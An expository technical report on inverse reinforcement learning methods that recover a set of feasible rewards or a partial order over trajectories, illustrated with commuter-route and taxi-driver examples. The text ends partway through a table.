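# Inverse reinforcement learning that recovers a set of rewards or a partial order

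## Rewards, partial orders and two ways to read a set

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine learning methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a number attached to each thing an agent can do in each situation, and trains the agent to collect a high total. In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner observes a person driving a car or guiding a robot arm and looks for a reward under which that behaviour makes sense. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 as a way to model how humans and animals learn and to supply a goal for a machine that has to behave well in some domain. They also thought a reward often describes behaviour much more compactly than a full list of what to do in each situation.

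In principle, a reward transfers to new conditions better than copied behavior does. A machine that has only copied a driver's steering on dry roads has little to guide it in snow, but with a reward that captures what the driver was trying to achieve, it can work out how to achieve that in snow too.

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, define one by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state, the probabilities of moving to each next state, and a discount factor γ that is at least 0 and less than 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A reward function assigns a number r(s, a) to each action a in each state s. A policy is a rule, possibly with some randomness, for choosing an action in each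 state, and following it produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of alternating states and actions. The value of a policy is the average total reward it brings, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. Tasks with a fixed end don't need the discount.

To infer a reward from behaviour, the learner must assume something about how people with a given reward behave. The simplest assumption is that they follow an optimal policy, meaning one with the highest possible value. Softer assumptions allow worse actions some of the time but make better actions more probable. Lazzati and Metelli point out that under any of these assumptions, even exact knowledge of the person's policy fails to single out one reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that several reward functions may have the same optimal policy. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best way to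 drive home unchanged, and setting every reward to zero makes every way home optimal. The learner can therefore recover only the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that fits the observed behaviour.

Each reward in such a set gives every trajectory a total, and so ranks the trajectories from best to worst. The learner can rank one trajectory above another only when all these rankings agree. The result is a partial order, which can leave some pairs of trajectories unranked. Economists were studying such orders decades before machines could produce them.

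### Rankings with gaps

The notation x ≿ y means that x ranks at least as high as y. The relation ≿ is a preorder if every option ranks at least as high as itself and the ranking is transitive, meaning that x ≿ z whenever x ≿ y and y ≿ z. *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) uses the term "partial order" only for a preorder in which no two different options tie.

Any pair of options falls into one of four cases. If only x ≿ y holds, the person prefers x, and if only y ≿ x holds, they prefer y. If both hold, the person is indifferent, meaning that x and y are equally good. If neither holds, x and y are incomparable, which Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, interprets as indecision. A preorder with no incomparable pairs is complete.

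A person who is indifferent between two options prefers neither, and so does a person who finds them incomparable, but a small improvement to one option can distinguish the two cases. If x and y are equally good, anything better than x is also better than y, by transitivity, whereas if they are incomparable, a slightly better version of x may still be incomparable with y.

Ordinary utility theory assumes completeness. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) recall in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that the theory's founders, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, thought it "very dubious" whether treating this postulate as valid was appropriate or even convenient. Robert Aumann found all the axioms of expected utility implausible as descriptions of people, but completeness was the only one he also found hard to accept as a standard of rationality.

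The link between sets of utilities and rankings with gaps is the unanimity rule. Let U be a set of utilities, each of which assigns a number to every option. Then

x ≿ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

Under this rule, x and y are indifferent only if every utility in U gives them the same value, but two utilities are enough to make them incomparable if one ranks x strictly higher and the other ranks y strictly higher. Welfare economists call the rule Pareto dominance, with one utility for each member of a population. *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) cites public policy and healthcare as areas where the rule is used.

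### Four routes to work

A commuter has four possible routes. Each route has a score for speed and a score for safety, and its utility is w times speed plus (1 − w) times safety, where w is a weight between 0.3 and 0.7. In the corresponding decision process, junctions are states and turns are actions. Each stretch of road contributes to both scores, and its reward is the same weighted sum of its two contributions. A route's utility is the undiscounted sum of the rewards along it.

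| Route | Speed | Safety | Utility | At w = 0.3 | At w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1 + 3w | 1.90 | 3.10 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 − 3w | 3.10 | 1.90 |
| A+ | 4.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 + 3.3w | 2.19 | 3.51 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5w | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Route A+ is a faster and slightly safer version of route A. It scores higher than A by 0.2 + 0.3w, which is positive for every w in the range. Route C never scores above 0.35, and the other routes never score below 1.9, so they all beat C. Route B beats A when w is below 0.5 and loses to A when w is above 0.5. B's score crosses A+'s where 1.2 + 3.3w equals 4 − 3w, at about w = 0.444. Both crossing points lie inside the range, so the unanimity rule leaves B unranked against both A and A+.

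A and B cannot be equally good, because A+ would then have to beat B, and under the unanimity rule it does not.

### From an order back to a set of utilities

The unanimity rule takes a set of utilities and returns an order. For a learner, it also matters whether some set of utilities produces any given incomplete order, and whether that set is unique.

The early work looked for a single utility. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's without requiring that people can compare any two alternatives. It uses a function that gives x a higher number than y if the person prefers x, and the same number if they are indifferent, but a higher number does not imply a preference. Evren explains that anyone who maximises such a function over a menu ends up with an option that nothing else on the menu beats. But somebody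 who had only the function with w = 0.6, which gives 2.8 to A and 2.2 to B, could not tell whether the commuter ranks A above B or has no ranking of the two. Aumann (1964), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom: A Correction*, withdrew one of the theorems as originally stated. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the order, or under a stronger form of the Archimedean assumption, which concerns how preferences behave when one mixes options by chance.

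Preserving the incomparable pairs in a preference relation takes more than one utility. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, used a vector of utilities to represent preferences that are in a certain sense "not too incomplete". A set of utilities can represent any preorder if neither the size of the set nor the form of the utilities is restricted. *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) attributes this result to Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*.

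The proof defines, for each option z, a utility that gives 1 to everything ranked at least as high as z and 0 to everything else. If x ≿ y, then by transitivity x gets a 1 whenever y does, so no utility gives y a higher number than x. If x ≿ y fails, the utility built from y gives 1 to y and 0 to x, so unanimity fails too. Conversely, any relation defined by the unanimity rule is a preorder, because "at least as large a number" is transitive. Evren and Ok found that the requirements stay surprisingly weak even for continuous utilities, unless the set of utilities must be finite.

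Yes-or-no utilities are not much use to a planner, because they don't measure how much better one route is than another, and a machine that acts under uncertainty has to assess whether a small chance of a bad outcome is worth taking. The theorem that matters most for reward learning therefore concerns lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved it in 2004, and Leonetti restates and extends it. The theorem uses two properties of a person's ranking of lotteries. Independence means that mixing p and q in the same proportion with any third lottery r leaves their ranking unchanged, so p ≿ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r, for any α strictly between 0 and 1. Continuity means that if pₙ ≿ qₙ for every n, and the two sequences converge to p and q, then p ≿ q. A ranking of lotteries over finitely many outcomes is a preorder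 with both properties if and only if there is a set U of utilities such that p ≿ q exactly when the expected utility of p is at least that of q for every u in U.

Independence is a substantive assumption about people's preferences, and its appeal depends on the mixing being random. McCarthy and colleagues remark that few people satisfy it for proportions of coffee, milk and sugar in a cup. A set of rewards automatically satisfies it. A policy's expected total reward is an average over trajectories, so every reward in the set respects independence, and so does the order that the set generates. A learner that outputs a set of rewards therefore assumes that the person's preferences satisfy independence, whether or not they do.

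Leonetti proved that the theorem extends to lotteries with finite support when the possible outcomes are countably infinite, but fails for every uncountable set of outcomes. McCarthy and colleagues found a similar failure in a more general setting, and a condition that restores the theorem in many of the uncountable cases. The problem doesn't arise with finitely many states, actions and steps, because there are then only finitely many trajectories.

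The set U is not unique. The order does not change if we multiply a utility in U by a positive number, add a constant to it, or add to U weighted averages of its members or limits of sequences of them. The theorem shows that two sets U and V represent the same order over lotteries exactly when these operations expand them into the same set. Formally, the closed convex hull of cone(U) plus all constants must equal that of cone(V) plus all constants, where cone(U) contains every positive multiple of every member of U.

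In the commuter example, every utility with w between 0.3 and 0.7 is a weighted average of the utilities at w = 0.3 and w = 0.7, so those two utilities give exactly the same order as the whole interval. Because no comparison of lotteries could distinguish the pair from the interval, it would be a mistake to read the pair as two rival motives and the interval as a continuum of motives. The order determines only the endpoints of the range, not whether some values of w are more likely than others.

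Even identifying the range of w requires lotteries. With the four routes alone, any range that starts below 0.444 and ends above 0.5 leaves the same pairs unranked, so 0.4 to 0.6 can't be distinguished from 0.3 to 0.7. If the commuter is offered a choice between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability 0.58 and C otherwise, the lottery is better only when w exceeds about 0.709, so a commuter whose range stops at 0.7 ranks B higher. If the probability of A rises to 0.61, the crossing point drops to about 0.689, which is inside the range, and the commuter can't rank the two options. Together, the two answers place the top of the range between about 0.689 and 0.709. Lotteries with more finely spaced probabilities would locate it more exactly.

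### Absence of knowledge and knowledge of absence

Suppose a learner has studied the commuter and returned the range from 0.3 to 0.7. This output could be right for two very different people.

One is a commuter whose w is 0.6. This person has no doubt about preferring A to B, but the learner lacks the data to rule out the other values. The other is a commuter who has no settled rate of exchange between speed and safety. To this person, any weight from 0.3 to 0.7 seems reasonable and none seems more correct than the others, and there is no further fact about w to find. The set, the order and the unranked pairs are the same in both cases, so neither the unanimity rule nor the representation theorems can distinguish the two people.

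Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, distinguish two readings of an unranked pair, and think both can be legitimate in different settings. On the epistemic reading, the pair expresses an absence of knowledge, because the order is an incomplete description of a complete ranking. On the ontic reading, it expresses a knowledge of absence, because the preferences themselves leave the pair unranked. Cailloux and Destercke note the same division among people who represent beliefs by sets of probability distributions. The statistician Peter Walley took such a set to be the belief itself, while robust Bayesians assume that one exact distribution exists but that they don't know which.

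Their two main examples come from the study of decisions with several criteria. Outranking methods, a group of decision aids, are designed to leave some pairs of options unranked. In a simplified version, option x ranks at least as high as y if it does at least as well on two or more of three criteria, unless y is ahead by 2 or more on some criterion, which acts as a veto. For example, let x = (0, 0, 2) and y = (1, 1, 0). Option x does at least as well on only one criterion, so it does not outrank y. Option y does better on two, but x is ahead by 2 on the third, so the veto applies and y does not outrank x either. The analyst already knows every score, every threshold and the rule, so more information could not rank the pair.

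Outranking also shows that not every ontic gap fits the unanimity rule. In an erratum, Cailloux and Destercke observe that the majority part of the method can be intransitive. They give the options (2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2), where each beats the next on two criteria and the last beats the first. The veto blocks all three comparisons in this example, but if the scores are halved, no gap is large enough for a veto and the full ranking becomes cyclic. No set of utilities can reproduce this ranking under the unanimity rule, which yields only preorders.

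The epistemic example is "necessary preference", from what the decision-aid literature calls robust methods. The analyst starts with a class of candidate rankings, discards those that conflict with what the person has said, and declares *a* necessarily preferred to *b* if *a* ranks at least as high as *b* in every remaining candidate. Suppose the person has said only that they prefer (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0), and the analyst assumes that a criterion on which two options are equal makes no difference to their comparison. Then (3, 0, 2) is necessarily preferred to (3, 4, 0), because only the shared first score has changed. The comparison between (1, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 2) remains unsettled. Formally, this is the unanimity rule again, applied to the remaining candidates. But here, as Cailloux and Destercke say, the analyst could in principle collect enough statements to leave a single ranking, which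 would settle every comparison.

The two readings can also be combined. The candidates may include rankings that themselves have gaps, in which case the analyst is unsure how far the person's own indecision extends. In the route example, the learner would know that the commuter has no settled w and that the commuter's range lies within 0.2 to 0.8, but would not yet know where that range starts and ends.

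Economists do not always keep the two readings separate. Leonetti motivates a single theorem by indecisive individuals, by groups whose members each have their own utility, and by preferences that nobody has fully elicited. Writers on inverse reinforcement learning tend to assume the epistemic reading. Lazzati and Metelli, for instance, posit an expert's reward and treat the members of the feasible set as equally plausible candidates for it. The question throughout the rest of this report is whether the field's methods could represent the commuter with no settled w, or only ignorance about the commuter whose w is 0.6.

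### What would tell them apart

Further evidence should have different effects under the two readings. If the commuter has a single w, more evidence of the right kind should shrink the range towards it. If the commuter has no single w, the range should stop shrinking once it reaches 0.3 to 0.7, however much the learner observes.

The phrase "of the right kind" matters because a range can also stop shrinking when new observations only repeat earlier ones. If the commuter with w = 0.6 chooses between A+ and B every morning for a year, they take A+ every time. Assuming they always choose the best route, the first morning shows that w is at least 0.444, and the rest add nothing. If A+ is closed one morning and they take A over B, the bound rises to 0.5.

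*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a general version of this effect. It assumes a person with one reward who acts near-optimally in a way the learner can model. Demonstrations in one environment leave some components of that reward undetermined, no matter how many the learner collects. Earlier work had shown that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics (rules for how actions lead to new states) can resolve the ambiguity. The paper's algorithm first cycles through the available environments, then collects demonstrations where they are expected to be most informative. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines to learn a reward that transferred equally well. So on the epistemic reading, a range that more demonstrations don't narrow is a reason to change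 the environment. The range begins to look like a feature of the person only if it remains after well-chosen changes, and even then the assumed model of behaviour could be wrong.

The same observation also means different things under the two readings. Cailloux and Destercke consider an analyst who has learned that a is a maximal element among a, b and c. On the epistemic reading, the analyst may conclude that the person prefers a to both of the others. On the ontic reading, the analyst may conclude only that the person prefers neither b nor c to a. If a commuter takes A when only A and B are open, an epistemic learner narrows the range of w to 0.5 to 0.7. A+ beats B for every w in that range, so the learner also concludes, without direct evidence about that pair, that the commuter would mind being sent along B when A+ is open. An ontic learner leaves the range unchanged and does not draw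 that conclusion.

Asking people what they prefer gives only partial evidence about which reading is right. The commuter with w = 0.6 will say "A", and the commuter with no settled w may say that neither is better. But people may not know their own preferences. Leonetti reports an interpretation of the theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok in which the person is unsure about their own future tastes, and such a person would also decline to answer.

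People's answers also vary with the form of the question. Cailloux and Destercke describe an experiment by Amos Tversky and colleagues on two programmes for a polluted beach, one that cleaned it completely for $750,000 a year and one that cleaned it partly for $250,000. When the experimenters asked 104 people to choose, 48% took the complete clean-up. They showed another 170 people one programme in full and the other with one value missing, and asked what value would make the two equally good. Only 12% of those answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up. Cailloux and Destercke take such reversals as evidence that people often lack a clear preference to report. A defender of the single w could reply that the preference exists and that one or both of the questions distort it. The experiment alone does not show which explanation is right.

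Behaviour also cannot reveal that a person's preferences are incomplete. Nishimura and Ok model a person with two relations. The first is a core of comparisons the person is sure about, which is transitive but may be incomplete, and which an outsider cannot observe. The second consists of the person's choices between pairs of options, and it is complete because the person has to pick one from each pair. Similarly, a driver at a junction turns left or right whether or not they have a preference, and the learner sees the same trajectory in either case.

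## The set of rewards that explains observed behaviour

The usual derivation of the feasible reward set assumes that observed behaviour, such as a driver's turn at a junction, is optimal under some reward, and works out which rewards would make it optimal. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first description of the whole set in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. For the next two decades, most researchers used the set to choose a single reward, such as the one that most clearly separated the expert's policy from the alternatives. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, instead estimated the set itself and left the choice of one reward for later.

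### From optimal behaviour to a formula

The derivation needs two quantities. V(s) is the expected discounted total reward of someone who starts in state s and follows the expert's policy. Q(s, a) is the total for someone who takes action a first and follows the expert's policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching each one. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of action a, which is what a single departure from the expert's policy would gain. A policy is optimal in every state exactly when no action has a positive advantage anywhere, because if no single departure helps, no series of departures helps either.

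A reward is therefore feasible if it gives zero advantage to every action the expert sometimes takes and zero or negative advantage to every action the expert never takes. The expert's own actions must have exactly zero advantage because their advantages average to zero by definition and none may be positive. If all the other advantages are strictly negative, the expert's policy is the only optimal one. In Ng and Russell's original version, the reward depends only on the state. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the immediate reward then cancels from the comparison, so the expert's action must lead to next states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

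This condition can test a candidate reward, but it doesn't say how to produce one. Metelli and colleagues turned it into a recipe. Rearranging the equation for Q gives r(s, a) as V(s), minus the discounted value of the next state, plus the advantage of a. If we write the advantage of an action the expert never takes as −ζ(s, a), with ζ(s, a) ≥ 0, every feasible reward has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − ζ(s, a) · [the expert never takes a in s],

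where the bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The recipe also works in the other direction. Choose any number V(s) for each state and any non-negative penalty ζ(s, a) for each untaken action. Under the resulting reward, V is the value of the expert's policy and the advantages are all zero or −ζ, so the expert is optimal.

*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) derives the corresponding formula for tasks that end after a fixed number of steps. In this setting there is no discount, and V and ζ may differ from step to step. The printed formula has a plus sign before the next-state term, but the equation for Q requires a minus.

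### A taxi driver with two places to wait

Suppose a taxi driver can be in the suburb or in the centre. In each period the driver either stays or leaves for the other place, and the discount factor is 0.5. We observe that the driver always leaves the suburb and always stays in the centre. Writing S and C for the two places, the formula gives

- r(S, leave) = V(S) − 0.5 V(C)
- r(S, stay) = 0.5 V(S) − ζ(S)
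- r(C, stay) = 0.5 V(C)
- r(C, leave) = V(C) − 0.5 V(S) − ζ(C).

Eliminating V and ζ leaves two inequalities: r(S, stay) can be at most the average of r(S, leave) and r(C, stay), and r(C, leave) can be at most 1.5 r(C, stay) − 0.5 r(S, leave). Any four numbers that satisfy both are a feasible reward, so knowing exactly what the driver does in every state does not determine any of the four.

| Reward | S, leave | S, stay | C, stay | C, leave | ζ(S) | ζ(C) |
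|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing matters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Likes waiting in the centre | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Dislikes waiting in the suburb | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dislikes leaving the centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Enjoys the drive in | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The last reward is not feasible because one of its penalties is negative. A driver who enjoyed only the drive into the centre would go back out to drive in again.

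A reward of zero everywhere is feasible for any behaviour in any environment, because we can always set V and ζ to zero. A reward of 1 everywhere is also feasible. A learner could exclude both by requiring every ζ to be strictly positive, but rewards arbitrarily close to zero would remain feasible.

### Why the set is so large

Some of a learner's uncertainty comes from finite data. The learner has to estimate where actions lead and what the expert does in each state, and errors in either estimate carry over to the estimated set of rewards. More samples bring that set closer to the true feasible set, but they don't make the true set smaller.

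Changing V by an amount Φ(s) in each state adds Φ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) to the reward, a change known as potential shaping. Along a trajectory, nearly all of these terms cancel. The first step adds Φ(s₀) and subtracts γΦ(s₁), the second adds γΦ(s₁) and subtracts γ²Φ(s₂), and so on, until only Φ(s₀) is left. Every policy that starts from s₀ gains the same amount, so the same policies are optimal under the shaped and original rewards. Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal either. No number of demonstrations of optimal behaviour in the same environment can remove these ambiguities.

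The freedom to choose ζ depends on what the learner assumes about behaviour. Someone who always acts optimally avoids a slightly worse action as strictly as a disastrous one, so their behaviour can't reveal how bad the untaken actions are, as Metelli and colleagues point out. Noisy behaviour reveals more. The common softmax model assumes that people take an action with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), where Q now allows for their own later noisy behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that two different assumptions lead to this rule. Economists suppose that a private random shock alters the appeal of each option in each period, while machine learning researchers suppose that the person gets a bonus for varying their actions. With suitable scaling, the two produce identical behaviour.

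Under softmax, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes a in s and V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp Q over all actions. Substituting this into the equation for Q gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

This is the earlier formula with the free penalty −ζ replaced by log π(a | s), which the learner can measure. Only V remains free, so two rewards produce the same softmax behaviour if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Kang credits this result to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it for economic choice models in 2002, and to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021). The learner can also determine the scale of the reward if it knows how noisy the person is. Otherwise it can't, because multiplying the reward and the noise by the same number leaves behaviour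 unchanged.

How much the learner can conclude depends heavily on the assumed model. Suppose the taxi driver leaves the suburb in 90% of periods and stays in the other 10%. A learner who assumes softmax behaviour concludes that leaving is better than staying by log 9, or about 2.2. A learner who assumes optimal behaviour has to conclude that leaving and staying are equally good, since an optimal driver would never choose the worse option.

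### What shrinks the set

Observing the same person in a different environment helps because potential shaping depends on the environment's dynamics. In the taxi example, let Φ be 0 in the suburb and 20 in the centre. The shaping then subtracts 10 for driving in, adds 10 for each period of waiting in the centre and adds 20 for driving out. As long as every trip succeeds, these changes cancel and the driver's behaviour stays the same. Now suppose that roadworks turn back half of all attempts to drive in, and the shaping subtracts 10 for every attempt. Under the table's reward for waiting in the centre, a policy of trying until the trip succeeds is worth 0.67 more than staying in the suburb for good. With the shaping added, it is worth 6 less, so the two rewards now lead to different behaviour.

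A record of what the driver did during the roadworks would therefore help to tell these rewards apart. For softmax behaviour, Cao and colleagues proved that demonstrations under two different discount factors can narrow the set of rewards just as a change of environment can. Even then, a constant added to every reward cannot be detected, because it does not affect behaviour in any such environment.

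A learner can also remove the ambiguity by assuming that the reward of one "anchor" action in each state is known, as economists often do. In Kang's example, a model of bus maintenance specifies the cost of replacing an engine. If the anchor's reward is zero, V must satisfy V(s) = γ Σ P(s′ | s, anchor) V(s′) − log π(anchor | s), which has exactly one solution, and that solution determines the rest of the reward. Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that doesn't restrict the preferences the model can represent. This is true in the original environment, but predictions for a new one can depend on which normalisation the analyst picked, as the roadworks example shows.

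Adversarial methods instead try to learn to separate the reward from the potential. They train a classifier to distinguish the expert's moves from the learner's, using a score with one term for the reward and another for the potential. Kang finds that this separates the two, and so removes the shaping ambiguity, only if the reward depends on the state alone, the dynamics are deterministic, the expert's data cover a sufficiently connected set of transitions, and training reaches an exact equilibrium.

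#### Experts who are known to be worse

Demonstrations from sub-optimal experts can limit the penalties ζ. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) adds demonstrators whose policies are worse than the optimal expert's by at most a known amount ξ. The motivating example is a racing team that can observe professionals, test drivers and trainees. If a trainee who performs at most ξ worse than the professional takes an action that the professional never takes, the penalty for that action can't be very large.

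In the route example, a commuter who chooses the better of A and B takes A, which shows that w is at least 0.5. Suppose a second commuter takes B, and we know that B is at most 0.6 worse than A by the first commuter's standards. Route A is better than B by 6w − 3, so w is at most 0.6. Together, the two choices place w between 0.5 and 0.6.

Poiani and colleagues show that each additional expert imposes linear constraints on ζ. If the optimal expert and a worse one are both deterministic, the penalty for an action that only the worse one takes can't exceed ξ. An extra expert adds no information if it copies the optimal one, and little if ξ is large. Estimating the narrower set also takes more samples when the worse experts choose at random among many actions, because the learner has to estimate how often they take each one.

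#### No optimal expert at all

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does not assume an optimal expert. Each demonstrator k has a declared slack εₖ, an upper limit on how far their policy falls short of the best one under the true reward. A reward stays in the set only if every demonstrator is within their own limit under it. Suppose two commuters share one unknown w, and one takes A while the other takes B, each with a slack of 0.6. The choice of A requires 3 − 6w ≤ 0.6, so w is at least 0.4, and the choice of B requires w to be at most 0.6.

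Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues show that the set is certain to shrink if the newcomer's slack is smaller than the share of time they spend on state-action pairs nobody has yet visited, divided by the number of pairs already visited. If earlier demonstrators covered 100 pairs and the newcomer spends a fifth of their time on new ones, the slack has to be below 0.002 to meet this condition. That limit looks strict partly because the paper scales all rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, which makes each one small. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the set can also shrink in some cases where the slack is larger.

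They then bound how badly the truly optimal policy could score under any reward left in the set. One bound is small if some blend of the demonstrators' behaviour is close to optimal and the slacks are small. The other applies even if no one is nearly optimal, but it requires each seriously wrong reward to violate some demonstrator's limit. This can happen if different people are competent at different things. Both bounds assume that no declared slack is too small, since that could exclude the true reward.

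Their first experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where the best policy takes the right action at each portal. They compared their method with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which fits one reward to the pooled data under a softmax-like model, and measured how far the best policy under the learned reward fell short. When each demonstrator knew only one portal, the shortfall for their method dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. The maximum-entropy method barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it tends to reward whatever the demonstrators do most often. When each successive demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, the shortfall fell from 0.428 to 0.002 for their method and from 0.594 to 0.330 for the maximum-entropy method.

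A second experiment trained a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score chains of calls to five arithmetic tools, with up to five demonstrators who could each use one tool correctly. It scored the correct chain higher than a nearly correct one in 70% of comparisons on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy. A constant reward would get 50%.

These experiments test only one reward from the set, which the method selects because it gives the demonstrators the largest lead over a poor baseline policy. This selection matters because the scaling excludes the all-zero reward but still admits a constant one. In the grid experiment, the researchers also set every slack to 0.1. When the right values are unknown, they suggest tuning the slacks like any other training setting, but the set is then no longer guaranteed to contain the true reward.

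### Estimating the set from samples

Researchers assess an estimated set by comparing it with the true set in both directions. They measure the distance from each reward in either set to the closest reward in the other. The largest of these distances is the Hausdorff distance. Lindner and colleagues use a related test, based on the values of the resulting policies, and compare its two directions to recall and precision. Recall alone is not enough, because a learner could achieve it by returning every possible reward.

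Metelli and colleagues traced the error in the estimated reward set to two sources. If the learner wrongly infers that the expert takes some action, the estimated set omits the penalty ζ that the action may carry. If the learner misjudges where actions lead, the value term is wrong by up to γ times the resulting error in the expected value of the next state. When the expert is deterministic, one observation of each state reveals the expert's action there, and the remaining effort goes into learning the dynamics.

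The amount of data needed grows quickly with the size of the problem. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted failure probability. If the learner can query any state and action, Lindner and colleagues need at most about H⁵SA/ε² samples for rewards of a fixed maximum size, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their algorithm AceIRL, which has to reach a state before it can learn about it, matches this figure in the worst case. Poiani and colleagues use the stricter Hausdorff criterion on the rewards themselves. They prove that, in the discounted setting with discount factor γ, any algorithm needs on the order of SA(S + log(1/δ)) / (ε²(1 − γ)²) samples for some problems. Halving ε quadruples this bound, and when S is large the bound grows with S².

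Estimation is easier under the softmax model. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study rewards that are weighted sums of known features, as in the route example. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. They count error in each direction in weight space by how strongly behaviour depends on that direction, so directions that demonstrations can't determine add nothing. The rate holds even if the person doesn't follow the softmax model, but the estimate then approaches the best-fitting weights, which need not describe what the person wants.

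#### When the learner cannot explore

Often the learner has only a fixed collection of recordings. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) show in *Offline Inverse RL* that no amount of such data identifies the feasible set if the recordings leave part of the environment uncovered. Whether an expert was right to avoid an action depends on where the action leads, and the learner can't find that out from recordings in which nobody tries it.

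They therefore estimate two sets of rewards. The smaller contains rewards that make the expert optimal under every model of the dynamics consistent with the data, and the larger contains rewards that make the expert optimal under at least one such model. The true feasible set lies between them, and no tighter bounds can be learned from the data. They also require the expert to be optimal only from the starting state, since recordings can't show what the expert would do in states it never reaches.

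In the taxi example, suppose nobody has ever left the centre, so the learner doesn't know whether the exit road leads to the suburb or loops back. Let the reward be 1 for waiting in the centre and 0 in the suburb, which makes V(C) = 2 and V(S) = 1. If the road leads to the suburb, the driver is right to stay as long as the reward for leaving is at most 1.5. If it loops back, the limit is 1. So a reward of 1.2 for leaving belongs to the larger set but not to the smaller one.

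With limited samples, the estimate of the larger set may not contain the true set, and the estimate of the smaller set may not lie inside it. PIRLO, an algorithm by Lazzati and colleagues, widens the larger set and narrows the smaller one enough to keep the true set between them with high probability. Under the unanimity rule, any trajectory comparison that holds for every reward in the larger set then also holds throughout the true set, but the rewards in the smaller set may agree on comparisons that the true set leaves undecided.

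#### Grading rewards instead of listing them

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove in *Reward Compatibility* that no algorithm can efficiently estimate the feasible set in large or continuous state spaces without further assumptions, even if rewards and dynamics are linear combinations of d known features. They propose grading each candidate reward by the gap between the best achievable total and the expert's total. Feasible rewards are those with a gap of zero. Under the infeasible taxi reward that gives 1 for the drive in, a driver who starts in the suburb gets 1, while the best policy, driving in and out forever, gets 1.33, so the gap is 0.33.

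The CATY-IRL algorithm decides whether a given reward's gap is below a chosen threshold. In the linear case it needs about H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² samples, which depends on the features but not on the number of states. The same rate applies whether the expert is optimal or falls short by an amount within a known range. Rewards need a common scale for their gaps to be comparable, because dividing a reward by 100 also divides its gap by 100. Without a common scale, a sufficiently small reward looks compatible with almost any behaviour, and the all-zero reward always has a gap of zero.

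### What the set ranks, and what it leaves unranked

Applying the unanimity rule to the feasible set shows which parts of the set matter for comparisons. If we add up the explicit formula along the trajectories of any policy π that starts in s₀, the value terms cancel as they did for potential shaping. What remains is

total reward of π = V(s₀) − Σ n(s, a) ζ(s, a),

where the sum covers the actions the expert never takes and n(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times π takes each of them. Shaping alters only V(s₀), which is the same for all policies. Changes of scale don't affect the order either. The all-zero reward, a nuisance for anyone who has to pick a single reward, is harmless here because it never contradicts another reward's ranking. All the disagreement comes from ζ.

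The expert's policy incurs no penalties, so it ranks at least as high as every other policy. For two other policies, the penalties can be any non-negative numbers, so the rewards agree only if one policy takes every untaken action at most as often as the other does. Here are the counts for four taxi drivers who start in the suburb:

| Policy | Stays in the suburb | Leaves the centre |
|---|---|---|
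| The observed driver | 0 | 0 |
| Stays in the suburb 20% of the time, then settles in the centre | 0.22 | 0 |
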